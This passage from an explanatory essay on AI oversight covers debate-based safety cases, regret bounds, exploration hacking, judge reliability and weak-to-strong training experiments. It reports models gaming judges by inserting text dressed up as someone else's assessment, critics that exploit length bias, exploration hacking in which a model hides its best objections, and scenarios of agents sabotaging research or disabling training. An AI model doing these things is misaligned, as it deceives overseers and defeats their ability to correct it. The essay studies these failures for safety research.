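| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

After 10,000 decisions, even the worst possible model would satisfy the bound. After a million, the bound allows an average loss of at most 0.1 per decision. With these values of ρ and C, the bound becomes informative only after k² decisions, so a developer who retrained ten times as often would reach that point after 100 decisions instead of 10,000.

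Mathematicians can prove a bound like this for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. Neural networks lack this property, but Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for them, as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. In 2026, Irving, Jacob Pfau and others from UK AISI's alignment team helped found a non-profit, Resolution, to look for stronger reasons for confidence in alignment. According to its launch announcement, guarantees of this general type exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders do not aim to prove one for neural networks.

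The bound also assumes that the training objective is correct. Christiano's argument assumes that developers can compute the true value of every possible output, but developers who use debate have only the judge's verdicts. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in a footnote by adding a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium.

Suppose ε′ is 2%. After a million decisions, the bound allows a loss of 100,000 from slow adaptation and 20,000 from the remaining errors, or 0.12 per decision. After 100 million, it allows one million from slow adaptation and two million from the remaining errors, or 0.03 per decision. The allowed loss never falls below 0.02 per decision, because retraining does not remove errors that the judge rewards.

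### The judge has to keep up

Continued training thus reduces the need to trust generalization by using much more verification. The developer needs a judge model's verdict on every answer and action for as long as the agent is in use, and the judge model must itself generalize.

Suppose researchers start asking the agent about a kind of neural network invented after people gave the verdicts used to train the judge model. The judge model decides debates about the agent's answers, and retraining moves the agent towards whatever the judge model rewards. The agent improves if the judge model judges these debates well, and otherwise learns the judge model's mistakes. The agent wins more debates in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the rewards which has happened.

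Developers could ask people to judge some of the new debates and retrain the judge model on their verdicts. This would help the model keep matching people's judgments, but would not show whether those judgments were right. Christiano recognized this difficulty in 2021 and thought that a central part of finding a good objective was generalizing from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't. Low stakes make it safe to learn from new data as it comes in, but someone still has to label the data correctly.

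Continued training may even make the judge less reliable. Irving compares it to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns moves that work only against that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. Similarly, debaters that train against the same judge model for years have that long to find its weaknesses. The calculation with ε′ = 2% assumes a constant error rate, but the rate might rise as debaters find those weaknesses.

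*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument more directly. It points out that earlier theory mostly assumed the debaters already knew how the judge would decide. In its version, the debaters never see the correct answers and have to work out how the judge decides from the verdicts, one question at a time. The paper then considers what happens if the judge gets some rounds wrong.

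In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each case, wrong labels do limited damage. Suppose a learner could master a problem after 10 mistakes if all the feedback were correct, but the feedback is wrong in 50 of 1,000 rounds. With the unspecified constants set to 1, an ordinary learner can make as few as about 82 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some debate problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to 10 × 50, or about 500 on the same assumption, so the agent would be wrong in half the rounds even though the judge was wrong in only 5% of them.

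Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems to be hard, and real debates may be much less sensitive to bad feedback. Their result still weakens the case for continued training, because Christiano's bound comes from ordinary online learning and they show that debate can be far more sensitive to bad feedback than that. It also makes the ε′ in the safety case harder to estimate, since a developer who knew how often the judge was wrong would not necessarily know how often the agent was wrong.

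Continued training helps with unfamiliar questions and with changes in the agent's behaviour, as long as the judge can recognize bad answers. But the judge model may not predict people's verdicts well on new debates, and people who judge well in mathematics may not judge well elsewhere.

### When one error can be catastrophic

The fourth claim in the safety case is that the remaining errors cannot do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as it could be, then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage its research. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are bad, it takes an average of 10 bad actions per run. The setting might be safe if sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but not if it requires 5.

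An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed, though. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth would also have an average error rate of 1%. It might behave badly whenever it received a question about one topic. It could do this without coordinating between runs, so resetting the datacentre would not prevent it. Retraining could stop it partway through the bad run, but only if the judge noticed the problem.

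The regret bound is not much use when a single decision can be catastrophic. In the earlier example, ρ was the loss from one ordinary mistake. Here, ρ would have to be the loss from a catastrophe, so with k = 100 and a million decisions, the bound would allow a loss equal to 100,000 catastrophes. The first catastrophe might also make retraining impossible, for instance if the agent disabled the training process.

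Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims both fail in a high-stakes setting. A developer would then need good evidence that the agent will behave well the first time it receives a new input, and that it is not faking good behaviour in training. Continued training was supposed to make this evidence unnecessary.

Buhl and colleagues offer two ideas, though they are far from confident in either. The first is to hold debates about many possible actions before the agent takes any of them. This replaces correction afterwards with checking beforehand, so it relies even more on the judge. The second is to find situations in which a model would behave badly and use them to create training data that resembles real use. If this worked, it would reduce the change in inputs between training and use. They also think some important work might be low-stakes anyway, such as safety research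 by early human-level systems under careful restrictions.

Even settings that really are low-stakes can go wrong. Christiano notes that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. UK AISI describes a related problem in which a task has many correct solutions and a misaligned model keeps choosing ones that serve some other purpose. For example, it might write code that does what the user asked but leaves openings for later attacks. If the debate is only about whether the code works, the model can win every time by arguing honestly.

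### Moves the debaters never try

Another problem would remain even if the judge never made a mistake. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids some behaviour that would earn a high reward so that training will not make it more common.

Suppose the model can make a decisive objection to a certain kind of false research result but hides it from people. When it plays Bob, it raises only weaker objections, so the judge hears no good reason to reject Alice's false result and sides with Alice. Bob's reward then stops rising, just as it would if Bob had run out of better arguments. The developer concludes that training has reached equilibrium, even though Bob could have done much better.

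Continued training doesn't solve this, because the same model supplies the objections once the agent is in use. Better judges wouldn't help either if they never heard the objection. UK AISI warns that exploration hacking can do harm even if every strategy that earns the highest reward is safe. Models can do this in at least some circumstances. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to hold back in this way, and further reinforcement learning failed to bring out the hidden abilities.

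The safety case therefore requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. They do not know how to get robust ones and call this a "major gap" in the sketch. Among their suggestions are these:

- Keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Alice was probably not holding back.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and keep the best. Its score shows roughly how well the debaters should be able to do.
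- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Look for signs of unexplored strategies in the model's internal workings.
- Train models to hold back on purpose and find out which methods stop them.

Several of these have obvious weak points. Bob and Alice are copies of the same model, so extra training for Bob achieves little if Bob is also holding back. A trusted model may be too weak to find the arguments a more capable debater is hiding. A method that works on models trained to hold back may fail on one that learned to hold back on its own, which is another generalization problem. Buhl and colleagues expect a solution to require new techniques for looking inside models.

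They are still optimistic, partly because the problem is fairly well defined. A developer only has to determine whether the model could have earned substantially more reward, not what counts as scheming or what the model wants. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward being right, because a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's mistakes. UK AISI's later agenda still treats exploration hacking as an open problem and repeats several of the same ideas.

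Debaters can also fail to reach the equilibrium even when they hold nothing back. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that an algorithm can quickly find the equilibrium in simple games whose strategies fit in a table, but they call it weak evidence because debate is not such a game. Lechner and colleagues have since found cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Resolution's announcement says a method like debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

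## What experiments show about trained debaters and their judges

For years, in most experiments on debate, researchers prompted existing models to argue, without training them to debate, and measured whether a judge then chose the right answer more often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters. The debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and had to defend the wrong one half the time.

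A developer also needs to know whether debate training improves a model's answers. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the first evidence that it reduces reward hacking, compared with training the same model against the same judge without a critic.

### How the judge held up

The model being trained was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The trained model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first but soon became better, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

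To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

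Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. The judge accepts 60 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of about 0.64. The model then learns to write more persuasively without solving any more problems, and the judge now accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The reward rises from 0.66 to 0.92 while MCC falls to about 0.29. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as such a fall in MCC during training.

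Without a critic, MCC fell steadily. The model learned to sound authoritative, take shortcuts, declare problems flawed and insert text made to look like someone else's assessment of its work. By 30% of the way through training, it inserted such text in about 90% of cases. The judge stayed the same, but as the text it read changed, its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, MCC stayed level for much longer. The model still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same pattern of hacking.

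Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Bob often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but rarely did so by the end. Training produced the same behaviour whether Bob's instructions were to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest possible evidence against Alice, because Bob gets a higher reward whenever Alice loses.

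In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't mind what Bob does, because only Alice's first answer matters once the model is in use. They would accept Bob lying if it led to better answers from Alice.

When the researchers told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and it provides little evidence about a model that has its own reasons to mislead.

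Differences in training also complicate the comparison. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly will probably take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, which could explain some of the delay, but it is a less natural explanation for the higher peak.

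### What the 45% measures

The 45% compares debate's gain over the baseline with the gain from training on the answer key, using peak accuracy on problems held out from training:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Both differences are small, so the result is sensitive to measurement error. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate's peak is 73.69%, and if that were the true figure, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The ceiling also comes from a single training run, compared with four for debate and three for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

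Finding the peak of each run took the answer key, and this flatters the baseline. Its 72.63% is what a developer could get by stopping at the right moment. A developer without a key would train past that moment and finish with a worse model. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so the stopping point mattered much less. The researchers consider this more important than the two extra percentage points, and they are probably right, since nobody can pick the best stopping point on the tasks that need debate most. (Weak-to-strong training has a similar problem.)

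In one check that doesn't need the key, they set versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training and recorded who won. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through the run and Alice at about 40%, which is roughly when accuracy levelled off too. A developer could use this kind of evidence to argue that training had come close to an equilibrium. But it shows only that neither player is still finding better ways to persuade this particular judge, which could happen after the judge had started making serious mistakes.

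### The word limit

These results depend on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques, which the theory of debate doesn't mention. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critiques grew much longer. Because the judge was biased towards longer text, Bob was soon winning on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

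The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty for going over. They don't say how they chose these limits, but all three produced similar peak accuracy and the headline result pools them, so there is no sign that the researchers picked a limit because it scored well.

Part of the reason for a limit was visible without the answer key, since anyone could see that the critiques were getting longer and that Bob was winning almost everything. But seeing that accuracy had collapsed, and that a limit fixed it, required the key. In research advice, many proposals really are bad, so a critic who wins 95% of the time might be doing the job well. Without a key, a developer would have to decide whether to restrict the critic without knowing whether its wins were deserved.

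A limit also has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues worry that preventing one kind of exploitation may also exclude substantive objections. For future experiments on tasks without an answer key, they suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth while training smaller models. This seems sensible for research, but a developer training the most capable model available would not have a more powerful judge to use.

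In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of exploitation using smaller open models and easier mathematics problems. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton's team think the difference arose partly because the model in the Wells study could already solve most of the problems, so Wells's team had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason.

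Alice can improve even as the judge gets worse. If Bob's bluster gets the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, Alice loses most debates, but her average reward is still six times as high for a correct solution as for a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions. Exploitation by Bob can therefore do less damage than exploitation by Alice, which directly rewards wrong answers. It becomes harmful when Bob can defeat correct and wrong solutions equally often, because the reward then carries no information about correctness.

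In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, on true labels in two ways. Bob learned to say whether Alice was right reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy, for Bob to learn from.

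The judge's task may also have been harder than it looks. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. So a judge who accepts Bob's objection may still have to solve the problem alone, which removes some of the advantage checking is supposed to have over solving.

Lengthening the debate with a rebuttal from Alice helped when the judge was weaker, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its responses to under 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding the rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy nearly up to the level reached with the normal judge.

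### What carried over to new problems

The validation problems were new to the model, but they and the training problems came from a random split of one set of competition problems. Testing on such a split can show whether the model memorized its training problems, but not whether the skills, or the judge's reliability, would carry over to another branch of mathematics, let alone to research advice. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits transfer to fields without checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

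In this narrow test of generalization, the model trained on the answer key earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the model trained on the judge's verdicts, with or without a critic. A smaller gap usually means better generalization, so this result seems at first to favour judges.

But the reward measures different things in the two cases, and a persuasive trick can carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. A manner that impresses the judge can help with every problem, whereas knowing how to count the paths across a grid helps with only a few. The researchers tested this by training on only a fifth of the problems. The gap widened a great deal for the model trained on the answer key and only a little for the baseline trained on the judge's verdicts. They conclude that learning to convince a judge, and to hack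 it, generalizes more easily than learning correct mathematics. They still can't fully explain the smaller gap and are investigating it.

This finding matters for the argument that debate needs generalization. If exploits spread to new cases more easily than skills do, then even a few training problems on which the judge is exploitable could change how the model behaves on many others, even if the reward generalizes well.

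Kenton and colleagues give a similar reason for working on debate. A coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests might become more willing to break rules whenever that gets results. They hope debate will catch cheating like this during training and so prevent the broader change. Their hope depends on checking during training, and on the assumption that a model supervised with fewer mistakes will behave better elsewhere. The mathematics experiment didn't test that assumption.

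### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked the narrower question of whether a critic makes a weak judge's labels more accurate. They did no training. In their baseline, a model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. They used competitive programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, both of which have answers a computer can check.

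The table gives the gain from debate in percentage points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns cover only correct verdicts and show how often the judge worked through the problem instead of summarizing what the debaters said.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
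|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the three successful pairs gained about 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. This kind of improvement is more useful in training, where accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

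Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of taking it on trust. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the researchers can't say which condition matters more. Because there were only five pairs, they treat their explanation as only a well-supported hypothesis.

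Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was at judging than the judge. The usual case for debate starts from the claim that judging is easier than doing. This was true of every stronger model: they solved 60% to 74% of problems by themselves and scored 76% to 91% when checking answers. But it was also true in the two pairs that debate didn't help, so it did not predict whether debate would work.

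Measuring that difference requires ground truth. Suppose the critic and the judge disagree about 100 answers. If the critic is right about 80 of them, the judge should listen, but if it is right about only 20, listening will do harm. The disagreements alone don't show which is the case. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure the difference on the kind of task they care about before using debate to assign rewards. Developers can do this for code. For research advice, they would have to measure it on code or mathematics and assume the result carried over, so the decision to trust debate would itself depend on domain generalization.

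The second condition may become more important once training starts. In the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's score, so they had largely adopted its opinion. That worked because the critic was free to agree with a correct answer and was not rewarded for winning. The trained Bob in the DeepMind study almost never conceded, so a judge who adopted Bob's opinion would reject nearly everything.

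A single critique produced the whole gain in these experiments, and rebuttals made no difference. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result for the weakened judge, because a rebuttal may change what debaters learn over many rounds even if it rarely changes a verdict. Elasky and colleagues say their method could not detect such an effect.

It might be better to have experts work through a dispute together than to ask a weak judge to settle it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models look together for the point on which they disagreed and let either change its answer. Weak AI judges then answered 62.1% of expert-level questions correctly, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But the method assumes that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, which is much of what oversight is supposed to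 establish.

### People and AI models as judges

All these judges were AI models, which researchers often use in place of people because they cost less and can judge thousands of debates. Carro and colleagues tested whether AI models and people judge alike by recording judgments from 507 people and comparing them with those of various AI models.

The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments, such as supercomputers that carry out a billion billion calculations per second. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The table shows the percentage of judges who picked the true statement.

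| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. With a single adviser instead of a debate, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) had also found that people with prior beliefs about contested topics judged better after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

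People gained more from debate than the AI judges did, but they did not end up more accurate than most of them. The larger AI models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly held its assigned belief more strongly. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with false beliefs. A model told what to believe is an imperfect substitute for a mistaken person, because it may just be following instructions.

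An experiment with AI judges is thus weak evidence about how people would do, and could overestimate or underestimate their performance. Someone might have concluded that debate doesn't work after testing only Claude Sonnet 4, or that it works for judges in general after testing only GPT-5.2. The difference between people and models also depends on the task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used a story that the judges could not read, people judged more accurately than models under every method.

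Kenton and colleagues would say that AI judges are the realistic case. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and nobody could read that much quickly enough to supply rewards. They expect each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules and audit the results. The DeepMind experiment tests that plan fairly directly, and the encouraging result with human judges is mostly irrelevant to it. The safety case sketched by UK AISI's researchers falls somewhere between the two, since its judge is a model that predicts people's verdicts, and neither study tested that kind of judge.

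These studies also did not expose people to debaters trained to beat them. Carro and colleagues used debaters that had been told to argue but never trained with rewards for winning, so the result doesn't show how well people would resist a critic with Bob's training.

A developer could get better labels from people by discarding those the judges were unsure about. People who read a debate in the main and group conditions were correct in 61.3% of their judgments. When they said they were at least 85% confident, 75% of their judgments were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. If the confident judgments come mainly from easier questions, a model trained on them would have to generalize to harder ones.

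### Errors that judges share

A judge's average accuracy may matter less than whether a debater can find the cases the judge gets wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) raise this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarize it, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards any of 100 unrelated claims. There is then about a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. A debater who knew which claim the judge had wrong could win by steering the argument to it.

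A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. The eight votes per solution in the DeepMind study all came from the same model, so averaging them reduced random variation but could not remove a bias the model showed every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI jurors are correlated, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the jurors always fail together. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of copies of a small Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of a stronger model, MiniMax.

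If the errors of n jurors have correlation ρ, the jurors are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, by a standard formula. Seven jurors are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.7, and to barely more than one at 0.95. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent, at least when all the jurors had the same instructions.

Stronger judges were also less biased in this audit, though not unbiased. A measure of bias towards longer text fell from 0.547 for the smallest model to roughly 0.13 for MiniMax. Bob exploited this kind of weakness before the word limit, so a better judge might allow a looser limit. But the test used the same harmless padding every time, whereas training would keep reinforcing whatever critic behaviour still swayed the judge.

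Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of AI models. When people voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting produced no significant gain for AI juries, and seven AI judges did no better than three. Discussion among seven copies of the same model slightly reduced accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%, while discussion among seven varied models raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the same-model juries, a lone judge was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

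The varied juries used both different models and different assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The researchers also assigned the statements that debaters argued for, so debaters couldn't look for claims that a particular jury would misjudge. The experiment therefore measures how often juries are wrong on average, while Voudouris and colleagues think the crucial errors are the ones a debater could seek out.

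## Where weak-to-strong training relies on verification

Weak-to-strong training has no judge, so it seems to avoid the problem of judges whom a clever debater can mislead.

The researchers who run the experiments do have the correct answers, though, and besides calculating PGR, they use them to choose a training technique, to decide when to stop training, and to find out afterwards whether the student learned the right thing. A developer whose task nobody can check would need another way to do these three things.

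OpenAI's original experiments from 2023 show this most clearly. The models are long out of date, but later researchers have mostly kept the design.

### Choosing a technique

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned students on the weak labels in the ordinary way, then looked for techniques that would do better. The best technique was different for each kind of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most | Limits |
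|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 25% with the widest gap between models | Rewarding confidence: nearly 80% | Slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors | A chain of models of increasing size | Small gains on language questions, none on preferences |
| Which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the replies, without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more | Still far below the ceiling |

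The confidence technique trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, with that answer rounded to a definite yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the student's own answer gradually rises to 75%. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 40% and the student leans towards yes. At that weight, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training pushes the student further towards its own view. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, and does harm if it is usually wrong.

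The technique also relies on knowing what share of the correct answers are yes. The researchers had balanced the language datasets so that this share was about half, and they set the rounding so that half the student's answers in each batch came out as yes. For an unbalanced task, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions. That avoids the need for correct answers, but if the supervisor predicts yes too often, so will the student.

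A developer probably could not have matched these techniques to these tasks without the scores. Burns and colleagues write that they checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods.

As a precaution, they also held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks, and adjusted the training settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets. The confidence technique still helped on most of the tasks. A developer could similarly choose a technique using tasks with known answers, then apply it to a task without them. But this assumes that the new task resembles the old ones in whatever way matters, and the chess and preference results show that a technique can work well on one kind of task and have no effect on another.

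The open-source research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, which is good evidence that the basic effect is real. But none of the group's attempts to strengthen the effect worked consistently. The confidence technique beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The technique had also done little for models of about these sizes in OpenAI's experiment, so the two results are consistent. They mean, however, that a developer who copied the most successful technique from the 2023 paper might have gained almost nothing.

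Whether some techniques help also depends on how accurate the weak labels are. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. A developer therefore has to know roughly how accurate the supervisor is to decide whether to use this technique. The supervisor's confidence might provide an estimate, since it matched the actual accuracy fairly well in these experiments, but the researchers knew that only because they had the correct labels to compare against.

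### Deciding when to stop

A student often improves for a while and then gets worse as it learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the two models is wide, the decline can start before the student finishes its first pass through the training data.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping each run when accuracy against the correct answers was highest gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. They call stopping this way cheating and say it is not a valid method, because a developer with a task that nobody can check would not have the correct answers.

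A developer could instead hold back some of the weak labels and stop training when the student agrees with them most. The researchers did this in their main language experiments. Stopping when the student agreed most with the correct answers was still about 10 points better, so stopping by the weak labels recovered only about a third of the possible gain.

The weak labels are a poor guide to the student's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right about 70 of 100 yes/no questions. Early in training, the student agrees with the supervisor on 60 of those 70 and on 10 of the 30 the supervisor got wrong, so the student is right about 80 questions. Later the student agrees on 66 of the 70 and on 22 of the 30, so it is right about only 74. Agreement has risen from 70% to 88% while accuracy has fallen from 80% to 74%, and a developer who watched only agreement would keep training.

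Better training makes the stopping point less important. When the gap between models was wide, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop gave an advantage of about 15 points, which the confidence technique cut to about 5. This partly answers the objection, although a developer still has to know that the technique suits the task.

On the preference data, using the correct answers to decide when to stop training added about 5 points to PGR. Combined with the extra training on replies, this brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but a developer couldn't count on the gain from the stopping rule.

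### Equal accuracy, different results

If a developer paid experts to check a sample of the weak labels and learned that 70% were correct, that would still be poor evidence of how well the student will do.

Burns and colleagues tested this by changing some of the correct answers to make several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. In one set they changed random answers, and in others the answers to the longest or the shortest questions. They also made a set with mistakes where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, and another where it was most confidently right. They compared these sets with the labels of a real weak supervisor.

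PGR and the course of training both varied widely between the sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but they quickly learned the pattern when the mistakes were on the longest questions. When the mistakes came from a real supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to copy them.

The kind of mistake matters because some mistakes are easier to copy than others. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where students could reproduce their supervisors' mistakes exactly, the researchers used a fixed list of features that a medium-sized model computes for science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first part of the list. The student could use all of it, so it could copy its supervisor by ignoring the remaining features. No features could predict the random mistakes.

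The extreme case is the experiment described earlier in which every question contained the supervisor's opinion and PGR fell to 0.002.

A developer could detect this failure without knowing any correct answers, by noticing that the student rarely disagrees with its supervisor. Interpreting the disagreements is harder, as it is with a critic and a judge. When student and supervisor disagree on 20 of 100 yes/no questions, the student is 10 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor if it is right on 15 of those questions, and 10 points less accurate if it is right on only 5.

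### Measuring the gain without answers

If its assumptions hold, the disagreement bound described earlier determines whether the strong model's disagreements with its weak supervisor count for or against it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved the original version, which uses squared error, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

The proof is geometric and represents each full set of predictions as a point, with one coordinate for each question. W is the supervisor's labels, T is the truth, and S is the trained student's predictions. The squared distance |W − T|² is the supervisor's error, |S − T|² is the student's error, and |W − S|² is the disagreement between student and supervisor.

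The theorem assumes that the set of everything the student can learn is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. It also assumes that the truth T is in that set and that training takes the student to the point in the set nearest to W. The bound then follows in four steps.

1. Move a small fraction λ of the way from S towards T. Because the set is convex and contains both points, the new point S + λ(T − S) is also in the set.
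2. The new point cannot be closer to W than S is, because S is the closest point in the set. Writing out the squared distances gives |W − S|² − 2λ(W − S)·(T − S) + λ²|T − S|² ≥ |W − S|².
3. Cancel |W − S|² from both sides, divide by λ, and let λ shrink to zero. This leaves (W − S)·(T − S) ≤ 0, so the lines from S to W and from S to T meet at a right angle or wider.
4. Expand the supervisor's error in the same way: |W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² − 2(W − S)·(T − S). Step 3 shows that the last term adds something or nothing, so the other two terms cannot come to more than |W − T|².

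Rearranging gives the bound, with the disagreement as the minimum improvement:

|S − T|² ≤ |W − T|² − |W − S|²

The convexity assumption holds if developers freeze most of the network and train only a final linear layer, which is a common way to adapt a model. Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement in simulations, and that the two were also close in models trained to predict the properties of molecules. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, where models choose between categories. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a mixture of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

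### When the truth is out of the student's reach

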